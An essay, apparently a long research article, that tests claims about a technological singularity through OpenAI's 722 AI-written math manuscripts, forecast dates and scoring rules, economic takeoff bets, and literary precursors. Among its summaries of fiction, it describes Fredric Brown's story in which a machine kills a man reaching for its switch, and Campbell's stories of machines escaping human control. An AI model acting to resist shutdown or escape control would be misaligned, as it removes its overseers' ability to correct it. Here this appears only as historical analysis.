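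TVN24's *Współzałożyciel Anthropic ostrzega. "Nie potrafimy jeszcze sobie wyobrazić"* describes Clark's claim differently, explaining the singularity as the moment when AI starts to outrun people's ability to control it. By that definition, the singularity hasn't arrived even in Clark's opinion, since TVN24 reports that he considers AI still under human control.

Clark quoted Vinge in support, but Vinge's singularity required greater-than-human intelligence. Without it, Vinge wrote in 1993, the result would be "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". A society with more discoveries than it can absorb might therefore be in Clark's singularity or only in the glut Vinge described, so falling behind is not enough to show that Vinge's singularity has come.

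Clark also hopes that people will supervise the AI systems. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Co-Founder Jack Clark Sees AI Driving US GDP Toward $44 Trillion* (2026) quotes him as saying that every scientist could oversee "hundreds or thousands of like-minded experts". A scientist who worked 40 hours a week and oversaw a thousand of them could give each one 2.4 minutes a week.

### 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of mathematical results on 6 October is the best case so far for measuring whether people can keep up. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and published 722 manuscripts on 372 groups of results. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, and a single AI agent produced nearly every result from one prompt.

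A day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts and revised 14 others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) explains that a wrong sign invalidated the central argument of one withdrawn manuscript, and that the other two depended on it. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that its internal audit found the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. If OpenAI is right, the quick withdrawals are weak evidence of how fast other mathematicians can check the work.

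By late November, about 42% of the main results had been formalised in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Infobae reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries mainly about the results that have not been formalised.

International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists major claims, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately, and an answer to a question about operator algebras that had been open since the 1940s. An independent advisory group consulted by OpenAI did not endorse the findings. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths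 Problems* (2026) reports that the group called publication the start of a process in which people still have to understand the work and connect it to what they already know.

Only a year earlier, checking had been quick. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from the collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the man who runs the website listing the problems replied right away that GPT-5 had only found existing solutions he had missed. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set AI systems ten unpublished problems in a challenge called First Proof. The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI* reports that the organisers got confidently worded proofs of all ten from existing systems, few enough for experts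 to read, and that only two survived expert review.

In August, OpenAI released another ten results in a 249-page manuscript. A computer had checked all ten proofs completely, according to Quartz (2026), but experts still needed several days to go through the text. Scientific American reports that they found that two of the most exciting results used earlier ideas without proper credit, which Lean can't detect.

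The October release had 372 groups of results, up from ten, in 722 manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own field, number theory. He thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Álvaro Lozano-Robledo of the University of Connecticut found even the roughly 40-page list of abstracts overwhelming.

If a qualified mathematician needs about two weeks to check one manuscript, checking all 722 would take one person about 28 years, or a hundred people less than four months. Specialists could therefore keep up with one release if enough of them were willing to spend their time on it. But if a similar release came every month, even a hundred people working on nothing else would fall behind by more than 500 manuscripts a month.

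Machines can help check proofs. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to develop its Navier–Stokes solution, and that formalising and verifying it took another 17 hours. If that ratio is typical, computers can check proofs faster than they find them. OpenAI may also be changing its practice. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yapay zeka modelleri matematik, bilgisayar bilimi ve fizikte üç bilimsel sonuca* describes three further results that the company says were confirmed in Lean, including a refutation of a widely believed hypothesis about how long some computations must take.

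But a correct proof can still be incomprehensible. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and said that as a journal editor he would have thrown it straight in the bin. Infobae reports that Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile was kinder, saying the papers he looked at were better at citing other authors. Kahn reports that some mathematicians think it will take months, perhaps years, to work through and understand the proofs.

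Even before AI, mathematicians sometimes struggled to keep up with new proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales submitted a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. After years of work, the referees said they were 99% certain it was correct but couldn't check it completely. Hales and his colleagues finished a computer-checked proof in 2014. The new problem is that many such proofs are arriving together, most of which took the AI an afternoon to produce.

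In 2007, Vinge had already noticed people falling behind. He cited "Edelson's Law", which holds that the number of important insights people *fail* to have grows exponentially, and he attributed this to progress being too fast for human minds. He thought people might have time to fix the problem if the singularity never came and progress slowed. He didn't conclude that the singularity had arrived.

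This suggests a better test than counting manuscripts. For each release, mathematicians could record how long it takes for half the results to be independently checked, and how long it takes for other people to use half of them in their own work. If checking gets faster each year while use gets slower, machines are keeping up with the mathematics and people aren't. A single large batch that people are slow to start using can't show this, because they may catch up later.

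### Testing from inside

Bostrom compares the singularity to a black hole, which implies that people would notice nothing as they crossed the event horizon, even though they would be "henceforth forever separated from the rest of the universe", as The Week quotes him.

A traveller crossing the horizon of a large enough black hole would feel nothing, but she could work out when she crossed if she knew the black hole's mass and her distance from its centre. If the black hole doesn't spin, its horizon lies about three kilometres from the centre for each solar mass it contains. People who want to know whether they have passed a technological singularity have no equivalent formula, and that is a bigger obstacle than the lack of any sensation.

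Bostrom's horizon is also a point of no return, which is different from a point beyond which nobody can predict. To test for it, somebody would have to try to turn back. Marcus argues that we can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off" and that we don't mainly because of greed. If he is right, we haven't crossed Bostrom's horizon, even if we forecast badly and leave many proofs unread.

Seth points out that an exponential curve looks steep ahead from every point on it. On such a curve, the value ten doublings ahead is 1,024 times the current value, whether the current year is 1926 or 2026.

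Seth's argument doesn't apply to every curve. On a hyperbolic curve like the one von Foerster fitted to population, the annual growth rate is roughly one divided by the number of years left before the curve reaches infinity. Growth of 5% a year means about 20 years are left, and growth of 10% means about ten. Someone living on such a curve could tell how close that point was by measuring the growth rate, as long as the curve continued to hold. Seth is right about impressions and exponentials, but he goes too far in saying that people could identify a singularity only in hindsight.

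People can also prepare now for a test in hindsight. Forecasters can seal their predictions today and open them in 2029, and mathematicians can record how many of the October proofs nobody has checked. Neither record would depend on how anyone feels at the time. If people do fall behind, they may need machines to do some of the measuring, and will then have to trust those machines. Lean partly solves this problem because its core program, which accepts or rejects proofs, is small enough for people to inspect, however long the proof is.

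## Predicted dates and predicted speed

The date is the easiest part of a singularity claim to test because testing it doesn't require a scale of intelligence. Von Foerster predicted that the population would become infinite on 13 November 2026, and that date has passed without this happening. Forecasts about machine intelligence have had more mixed results so far.

| Forecaster | Event | Date | Status in December 2026 |
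|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not within the twentieth century | Failed |
| Moravec, 1988 | Enough computing power for human-level AI | Before 2010 | Met, on his own estimate of the brain |
| Vinge, 1993 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 | Open |
| Moravec, 1998 | Human-level AI, then intelligence far beyond it | 2040, then 2050 | Open |
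| Kurzweil, 2005 | $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain | Around 2020 | Missed |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | The singularity | 2045 | Open |

Vinge's thirty-year deadline for the means to create superhuman intelligence fell in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. If the technology behind GPT-4 eventually leads to superhuman intelligence, Vinge's prediction was accurate to within a month, but nobody can judge it yet.

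### What a missed date refutes

Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power shows why a failed forecast is hard to interpret. He estimated that a brain performs about 10 trillion calculations per second, and supercomputers passed that figure by 2002. Anyone who expected human-level AI to follow by 2010 was assuming that hardware would keep improving, that Moravec was right about the brain, and that the software would come once the hardware existed. Hardware did keep improving, so the absence of human-level AI in 2010 counts against the other two assumptions taken together, but it doesn't show which was wrong. It also doesn't count against the definition of human-level AI.

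A missed date is even less informative when the forecaster gave no reasons for it. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) cite a 1962 forecast by Good as an example of a date based simply on the forecaster's feelings. Missing a date like that shows only that the feelings were wrong.

Forecasts that extend a trend have assumptions too, but they are harder to see. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) suggests imagining that history had gone slightly differently and checking whether the trend would have survived. Hanson's sequence of economic modes does badly on this check, because the industrial revolution could easily have come later if Europe had had less coal. Moore's law does much better, because it is hard to imagine an industrial civilisation lasting the past fifty years without steadily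 improving its chips. Kurzweil's computing trend passes for the same reason. His wider law of accelerating returns, which includes biological evolution, fails because a meteor could have set life back by millions of years. The check relies on people's intuitions about alternative histories, so it is better at finding hidden assumptions than at refuting them.

Kurzweil's miss in 2020 matters more for his later dates than Good's does, because it concerns the trend itself. In 2020 a $700 graphics card could do about 3 × 10¹³ calculations per second, so $1,000 bought roughly a two-hundredth of the 10¹⁶ he expected. Counting the less precise calculations that neural networks use would reduce the shortfall to a factor of about 30. If the calculations $1,000 buys double every year, his date was between five and eight years too early.

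### Moving the date

Forecasters should change their dates when the evidence changes. In April 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because METR's time horizon was doubling faster than his group had assumed. The group had moved its dates later a few months before. The revision was honest because the old dates are on record, the group explained what had changed, and the same kind of evidence could have moved the date either way.

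If a forecaster says "twenty years from now" in 1980, 2000 and 2020, each date can fail, but if the forecaster treats every failure as a delay, no observation will ever count against the underlying claim. Kurzweil deserves some credit for keeping to 2029 as his date for human-level AI since at least 2002. In 2024 he reaffirmed both that date and 2045, his date for the singularity.

A forecaster can also keep the date and quietly redefine the predicted event. If no machine has reached human level by the end of 2029, someone could decide that "human level" only ever meant good conversation. Armstrong and colleagues recommend judging a forecast only as its author first wrote it, since people tend to misremember their own predictions as better than they were.

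### Scoring a probability

Good said only that his machine was "more probable than not", so its failure to arrive wouldn't prove him wrong. Somebody who gives events a 60% chance should be wrong four times in ten. The same problem applies to the surveys of AI researchers summarised in *Superintelligence Reading Group 2*. The median researcher gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2022, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. It didn't arrive by 2022, which is consistent with the 10% estimate.

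The Brier score makes such forecasts comparable. Suppose two people give these chances that human-level AI, on an agreed definition, will exist by the end of each year:

| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 30% | 50% | 70% | 80% |
| Sceptic | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |

If it arrives during 2028, the outcomes are 0, 1, 1 and 1. The optimist scores

(0.3² + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2²) / 4 = 0.12

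and the sceptic scores 0.54, which is far worse, since lower is better. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, the optimist scores 0.37 and the sceptic 0.02. If it arrives during 2030, the sceptic still wins narrowly, by 0.17 to 0.22, for having rightly doubted the three earlier years.

Neither would have proved much, because all four scores depend on a single event. A forecaster needs a record of many separate events before anyone can tell skill from luck.

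### Kurzweil's marks

Kurzweil has such a record, since his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* describes life in 2009, 2019, 2029 and 2099. Armstrong and colleagues divided the part on 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them in random order. A prediction counted as true if it had come true by 2011. *Assessing Kurzweil* also reports a less careful exercise on a site called Youtopia, where volunteers judged the predictions more harshly. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports how a later panel of 34 judged the 2019 predictions.

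| Assessors | Year | True or weakly true | False or weakly false | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned by Kurzweil, 108 predictions | 2009 | 94% | 6% | – |
| Commissioned by Kurzweil, 147 predictions | 2009 | 86% | 14% | – |
| Nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 46% | 11% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 2009 | 30% | 57% | 13% |
| 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 67% | 10% |

Some of the disagreement comes from how people divide up the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, while local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true. Someone who treated the sentence as one prediction would probably have marked the whole sentence false.

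The percentages also don't account for how hard each prediction was to get right. *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019* told volunteers that "people will breathe oxygen" would count as true. The 2019 prediction they rated most accurate was that a human underclass would still be an issue. They unanimously rejected five others, including one that phone calls would routinely include 3D images projected through people's glasses or lenses. Armstrong and colleagues considered 42% impressive because many of the 2009 predictions were quite specific. That seems fair, but nobody graded a rival futurist the same way, so it isn't clear how impressive 42% is.

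They were much less impressed by Kurzweil's opinion of his own record. They concluded that he makes poor use of feedback, and that his model of computing trends deserves more trust than his personal judgement. The 2019 results and the miss on computing power have since made the model look weaker.

A common defence is that Kurzweil gets the events right and the dates wrong. Two of his predictions for 2019, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true a year late, but because of a pandemic. The defence can be tested against the rest of the list. If his dates are ten years early, most of the predictions for 2019 should be true in 2029, and if everything takes twice as long as he expects, they should be true in 2039. He forecast the singularity 40 years ahead, so the first error would move it to 2055 and the second to 2085. Kurzweil can hardly call such delays unimportant.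 According to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism*, he tells audiences that technology businesses often fail because they get the timing wrong, even when they build what they intended.

### Always twenty years away?

Armstrong and Sotala looked for patterns in a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each forecast to a single year, taking the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range. The dates varied widely, with a standard deviation of 26 years even when those beyond 2100 were excluded.

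In 34 of the 95 cases, the forecaster expected human-level AI in 16 to 25 years. That is close enough to make the forecaster's work seem important, but distant enough that nobody will check the date during their career. The pattern is suspicious, though it doesn't show that any one person kept postponing the date.

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. The law seems to be false. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

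Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding was that experts and non-experts predicted similar dates. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this to a spreadsheet mistake. Sotala (2016) agreed in a post with the same title, explaining that his coding of the data had been misunderstood. The 2014 paper repeats the mistaken finding. The result that predicted dates vary widely still stands, because it doesn't depend on who counted as an expert.

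### A bet with written rules

Wired's *Wanna Bet?* complained in 2002 that people rarely revisit predictions about the future, except for the few that came true. The article introduced Long Bets, a project that tracks wagers until they are settled. In one, Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The $20,000 at stake will go to charity.

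They published the rules in *A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002). Three judges each hold two-hour text conversations with one computer and three people, making 24 hours of interviews in all. The judges must not know the human contestants, and nobody may use machine intelligence to help them. The computer has to do two things:

- convince at least two of the three judges that it is human;
- get a median ranking for humanness at least as high as those of two of the three people.

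The second condition is strict, because even a machine indistinguishable from a person would finish in the top two of four only about half the time, ignoring ties. Each session has at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer must pass. A committee with one member from each side and a neutral third has to settle such details.

Kapor and Kurzweil can change the rules of their bet only if those rules turn out to be inconsistent, unfair, unworkable or contrary to Turing's intent, so the loser would find it hard to redefine the test in 2029. The bet continued after the organisers of a 2014 contest announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test with much shorter conversations than the bet requires. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, although accepting it would have helped his side.

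Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win the bet. In October 2025, they put the chance of a yes to Barnett's (2020) question, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*, at 85%. A win would confirm Kurzweil's date for the test, but it would confirm his date for human-level AI only if two hours of conversation is a good enough measure.

### What today's dates refer to

Current forecasts for AGI and similar milestones range from 2028 to the next century, but they concern very different events:

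| Forecasters | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, April 2026 | An AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for their work | Mid-2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a Turing test, a language test and a maths exam, and learns an old video game | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a harder Turing test and exams in many subjects, writes programs, and assembles a model car | October 2032 |
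| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | AI outdoes a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical job | 2050 |
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines could fully automate every occupation | 2116 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that condition, the date would be later.

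Forecasts from the same group show how much the wording matters. The two Metaculus dates are four years apart, and a machine that can build a model car needs dexterity as well as intelligence. In the AI Impacts survey, the gap is 69 years. But occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task better than people could presumably do every occupation too. Because the two milestones are nearly the same, most of that gap comes from how people respond to the question rather than from a real difference between them.

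Changing the group of forecasters can matter much less. Superforecasters answering the Institute's question gave 2047, only three years earlier than the experts. This doesn't prove that Metaculus users would agree with them under a single definition, because nobody has asked both groups exactly the same question. Still, anyone who compares 2028 with 2050 is comparing milestones at least as much as opinions.

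### Hours or decades

Forecasters disagree at least as widely about how long takeoff will last. Vinge's hard takeoff would be over within 100 hours. Moravec's dates put ten years between human-level AI and intelligence far beyond it, and Kurzweil's put 16 years between human-level AI and the singularity. In the older surveys of AI researchers, respondents collectively gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within 30 years.

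Walsh quotes Bostrom's 2002 prediction that machines would roughly match people only briefly, and asks which people Bostrom meant. If machines overtake the average person in 2028 and the cleverest in 2034, and superintelligence arrives in 2036, then takeoff lasts eight years counting from the average person, or two counting from the cleverest. Walsh sees no reason why human intelligence should be a tipping point, since it is only part of a scale that runs from cockroaches upwards.

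### Christiano's doubling test

In 2018 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano avoided this problem by using economic growth, rather than machine progress, to measure takeoff speed. He defined a takeoff as slow if world output completes a doubling over four years before the first one-year doubling begins.

Christiano's "slow" takeoff would be by far the fastest growth in history. Output that doubles in n years grows by an average of 2^(1/n) − 1 a year, which is 18.9% for a four-year doubling and 100% for a one-year doubling. World output now grows by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Growth averaged only about 5% even in the boom from 1950 to 1973.

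Two invented histories show how the test works:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Output after year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 10% | 15% | 25% | 30% | 100% | 2.06 times the start |
| Sudden | 3% | 3% | 3% | 3% | 100% | 1.13 times the start |

Both economies double in year 5, but only the first had already doubled over the previous four years.

Hyperbolic growth usually counts as slow by this test. In Sandberg's general formula, each doubling takes 1/2^(φ−1) as long as the one before. With φ = 2, the doublings take eight, four, two and one years, which easily counts as slow. Growth still counts as slow for any φ up to 3, where a one-year doubling directly follows a four-year doubling. A new economic mode of the kind Hanson described, which might start tiny and double every month, would not count as slow.

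The test gives a clear result whichever doubling comes first, but it has no deadline, so it would never be resolved if neither happened. People who expect a sudden takeoff can also object that the test measures the wrong thing, since superintelligence could arrive well before the economy made much use of it.

*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out a bet agreed in August 2026. The philosopher William MacAskill and two others win if American output per person, adjusted for inflation, rises by at least 15% in a year by the end of 2033. Otherwise, the economist Benjamin Moll and one other person win. MacAskill's side has staked $60,000 against $240,000, so his side of the bet is worth taking for anyone who puts the chance of such growth above 20%.

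The terms exclude recoveries from recessions by measuring growth from the highest level that output per person had reached at least a year earlier. In the second quarter of 2021, American output was about 12% higher than a year before but barely above its previous peak, because the pandemic had shut much of the economy in 2020. The population figure must also count only humans, in case official statistics ever include AI systems.

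At 15% a year, output doubles in about five years, slightly longer than Christiano's four-year doubling. MacAskill's side would win the bet if growth were faster than 15%, whether it sped up gradually or all at once, so the bet tests when an economic explosion happens, not how suddenly. Despite the title, AI would not have to cause the growth.

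## Whether science fiction originated the idea

Dates can also help test the claim that science-fiction writers originated the idea of a singularity. If they did, the earliest texts that contain it should be stories. The claim seems plausible because Vinge, who made the word famous, was a novelist. The idea has at least four parts, with different histories. The table gives the earliest clear statement of each part that historians and commentators have found, up to 1982.

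| Part of the idea | Non-fiction | Fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Machines surpass people | Thornton, 1847 (a joke); Butler, 1863 (a satire) | Butler's *Erewhon*, 1872 |
| Machines design better machines | Good, 1959 | Wright's "Automata", 1929 |
| Change accelerates to a break | Adams, 1909 | Wright's "Automata", 1929 |
| Nobody beforehand can describe the far side | Thornton, 1847 (a joke); Adams, 1907 | Wright's "Automata", 1929 |

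No search can prove that a text was the first to describe an idea, because an earlier one may still turn up. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, a survey of early writing about machines that reproduce and evolve, warn that they searched mainly in English. Their 2020 book on the subject missed several authors, including a German inventor and a Hungarian satirist, whom Taylor (2023) added in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*. Some of the dates in the table will probably change too as earlier texts are found.

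### Machines that surpass people

In 1847 R. Thornton, the editor of an American religious magazine, wrote about a new mechanical calculator. He feared that it would harm schoolchildren by sparing them mental effort. He then joked that such machines, once perfected, might "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" and produce ideas "beyond the ken of mortal mind". The joke combines superhuman machines, self-improvement and incomprehensibility, but there is no sign that any later writer on the list had read it.

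Samuel Butler was a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand when he read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, Butler (1863) argued that people were creating their own successors and would in time become "the inferior race". People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine.

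Butler pointed out that machinery already helped to make machinery, but his machines don't design anything. People improved them by keeping the designs that people found useful. He first said that people would always control the birth of new machines, then allowed that machines might one day develop reproductive organs of their own.

Samuel Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), about a country whose people destroyed their newer machines after reading a treatise on the danger. The treatise claims that there "seem no limits" to what accumulated improvements could achieve, but people still make those improvements.

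Taylor and Dorin (2020), in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, see "glimmerings" of the singularity in Butler's letter. That is fair for the first part of the idea but misleading for the last, which is Vinge's view that nobody could describe life under such machines. Butler described it without difficulty. He wrote that the machines would feel no envy or guilt, that their minds would be in "a state of perpetual calm", and that they would treat people kindly because they needed them.

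Whether fiction came first here depends on how one classifies jokes and satires. If Thornton's remarks and Butler's letter count as non-fiction, non-fiction came first. If only serious claims count as non-fiction, *Erewhon* came decades before the 1951 lecture in which Turing predicted that machines would outstrip people. But the economist Alfred Marshall was earlier than both. In about 1867 he told a Cambridge discussion club that a powerful enough machine might discover laws of nature unknown to people. He meant it as philosophy, but few people heard him, and his paper stayed unpublished until 1994.

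### Machines that design better machines

Machines that make machines are an old idea. In 1802 William Paley imagined a watch that could produce another watch, and in 1833 the inventor John Adolphus Etzler published a plan for a society without work, run by machines that would manufacture more of themselves. Taylor reports that Etzler's financial calculations assumed ten times as many machines each year. That means doubling about every three and a half months, which is faster than almost anything in modern AI forecasts, though later machines would be no better than earlier ones.

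In 1891 the American author Wilford Hall considered machines that invent more complex machines and treated the idea as absurd. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, he was arguing that life needed a creator, and he drew an analogy with inventors, none of whom expect a machine to do this.

The earliest story known to make the idea central is "Automata", which the British writer S. Fowler Wright published in the American magazine *Weird Tales* in 1929. In the story, machines come to design their own offspring, and humanity dies out (Taylor and Dorin, 2020, *Robot Evolution and the Fate of Humanity*). Edmond Hamilton's earlier story "The Metal Giants" (1926) comes close to the idea. An artificial brain builds giants to fight for it but deliberately makes them too weak to rebel, which implies that it could have built an equal.

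John W. Campbell's *The Last Evolution* (1932) often gets the credit instead. The story begins with aliens attacking Earth in 2538. The machines of the time, which a human scientist already calls "far more intelligent than we", take a day to build a new kind of brain named F-1. F-1 wrecks its own generators building a better machine, F-2, which then builds a power plant five hundred feet high and uses it to create a being of pure force. This being attacks F-2, which has to destroy it, so the story also contains an early version of Good's worry about whether the machine would be docile. F-2's second being sends the aliens home, but too late to save humanity.

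This is a fast chain of machines designing better machines, but it differs from Good's explosion in two ways. First, the machines rely on human intuition. F-1 starts from a scientist's half-formed thought about hydrogen, and F-2 says it is going to build what the scientists "hinted". Second, Campbell's chain ends, as his title suggests. F-2 narrates from about 125,000 years later, when beings of force fill the solar system, and mentions nothing better than them.

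In Campbell's "The Machine" (1935), the people of another planet build a thinking machine and order it to make better versions of itself, which it does without their help. The final machine looks after them so well that they degenerate, so it leaves the planet for their own good.

Two short stories from the 1950s also appear on lists of precursors. In Fredric Brown's "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers on 96 billion planets and ask whether there is a God. "Yes, *now* there is a God," the machine replies, and lightning kills the man who reaches for the switch. The story is about losing control of a machine, but people design and build that machine, and it doesn't improve itself.

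Isaac Asimov's "The Last Question" (1956) is much closer to Good's idea. Each of its later computers "designed and constructed its successor", which was more capable, and people had long since stopped taking part. The story clearly describes recursive self-improvement, but not an explosion, because each computer spends a million years or more gathering the data it needs to build the next one.

In non-fiction, von Neumann argued in a 1948 lecture that an automaton above a certain level of complexity could build others more complicated than itself. That answered Hall, but a more complicated machine isn't necessarily more intelligent. Good first suggested an intelligence explosion in 1959, thirty years after "Automata".

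Science fiction's claim to have originated the idea is strongest for the mechanism that later writers associate with Good, machines designing better machines. A story can simply have a machine build a better one, but Good argued that this should be expected because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity. He also concluded that the process would run away, which it does not do in Campbell's short chain of machines or Asimov's slow one.

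### Acceleration, and a future nobody can describe

The Marquis de Condorcet wrote his history of human progress while hiding from the French revolutionary authorities, and it appeared in 1795, after his death. Mahendra Prasad argued in *AI Magazine* in 2019 that the book contains the first hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, including a mathematical model. Lara and colleagues also put Condorcet first, but they do so in one sentence and give no argument.

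Prasad has a point about feedback, since Condorcet wrote that progress in the sciences improves teaching, which in turn speeds up the sciences, without end. He also distinguished two senses in which human life might lengthen "indefinitely". It might approach a ceiling without ever reaching it, or eventually exceed any figure one could name. This distinction is close to the modern dispute over whether growth curves level off.

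But Condorcet described human minds improving through schools, better instruments and perhaps heredity. He predicted no machine intelligence and no break after which human affairs could not continue, so he didn't propose an "intelligence explosion" in Good's sense. Someone who had never read Good would probably describe Condorcet's book as a theory of education and progress. Asking how such a reader would describe a work is a useful check on any supposed precursor.

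The American historian Henry Adams has a much better claim to the third part. In *The Education of Henry Adams*, privately printed in 1907, he used the world's coal output as a measure of progress and found that it had doubled about every ten years since 1840. In an essay written in 1909 and published in 1919, he calculated a date. He supposed that the length of each phase of history, in years, is the square root of the length of the previous one. The mechanical phase had lasted 300 years, from 1600 to 1900, so the electrical phase would last about 17 years and the next one about four. Human thought would then reach the limit of its possibilities in 1921. He added that if the mechanical phase ended a century later, the limit would come in about 2025.

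Both dates have passed, but the method could not have worked anyway, because the square root of a duration depends on the unit of time. If Adams had counted the 300 years as 3,600 months, the square root would have been 60 months, and the electrical phase would have lasted five years instead of 17.

Fiction contains little comparable to this. Wright extrapolated the accelerating technology of his day until machines no longer needed people, but his story spans a vast stretch of time. The clearest statement by a science-fiction writer is in a 1952 essay by Robert Heinlein, who drew a curve of human achievement and argued that it would keep rising ever more steeply, though he foresaw no break. Ulam published his sentence about an approaching singularity in 1958, and von Foerster published his date in 1960.

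The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem also put his most careful thinking on the subject into non-fiction. In *Summa Technologiae* (1964) he pointed out that science was growing exponentially and would eventually run out of people to become scientists. He considered automating the discovery of knowledge as one way around this limit. He also discussed machines that amplify intelligence, and warned that people might hand over decisions to a "black box" whose reasoning they could not follow. Lem expected a crisis in the growth of knowledge, and thought civilisation might win, lose or draw. There is therefore better evidence that science-fiction writers contributed to the idea than that their stories did.

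Adams again preceded the storytellers on the fourth part, unless Thornton's joke counts. He wrote in 1907 that an American living in the year 2000 would think "in complexities unimaginable to an earlier mind". He meant people with unlimited power, not machines. Wright applied the thought to machines in 1929. He wrote that people of the early twentieth century could no more have conceived what was coming than the first ape to pull branches together for shelter could foresee a cathedral dome.

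In Campbell's story, the being of force tells the aliens that its intelligence is "beyond your comprehension". The line resembles Vinge, but the being says it to impress a defeated enemy, and F-2 describes the world afterwards without trouble.

Lem took the problem of portraying a superhuman mind most seriously, and he could do it only by having the mind simplify its thoughts for people or by leaving its thoughts out. *Golem XIV*, which he published in parts in 1973 and 1981, consists mainly of lectures by a military supercomputer that has lost interest in war. Golem has to simplify its thoughts for its human audience, and it describes levels of intelligence above its own, separated by zones of silence. A more powerful machine called Honest Annie doesn't talk to people at all. Golem eventually falls silent too, and nobody knows why.

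### Who had read whom

Publishing an idea first doesn't show that a writer influenced later ones. In 1879, seven years after Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*, George Eliot published a chapter about machines that repair and reproduce themselves and replace humanity. Butler thought she had copied him. *Babbage Meets Darwin* leaves open whether she did, because Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication and knew the science of her time well enough to think of the idea herself. Asked where such ideas come from, her narrator answers that they seem to be "flying around in the air". Similar ideas in two texts are therefore weak evidence that one author drew on the other, and a written acknowledgement is much stronger evidence.

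In his 1951 lecture, Turing said that machines would probably take control at some stage, in the way Butler had described in *Erewhon*. This is a documented link between fiction and one of the founders of computing, but it covers only the first part of the idea. Turing expected machines to sharpen their wits by talking to each other, and he said nothing in the lecture about machines designing their successors. Butler had himself started from Darwin, so this line of influence begins in science.

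Good worked with Turing at Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, during the Second World War, and the two discussed thinking machines. But there is no evidence that the idea of an intelligence explosion passed from Butler through Turing to Good.

Good did acknowledge science fiction in general. Right after the passage on the intelligence explosion in his 1965 article, he wrote, "It is curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction." He added that science fiction is sometimes worth taking seriously. The remark shows he knew that science fiction writers had made the point before him. It doesn't show that he got the idea from them, and he named no story in that passage. "This point" is also ambiguous. The sentence just before it is about keeping the machine under control, so Good may have meant the danger of losing control rather than the explosion.

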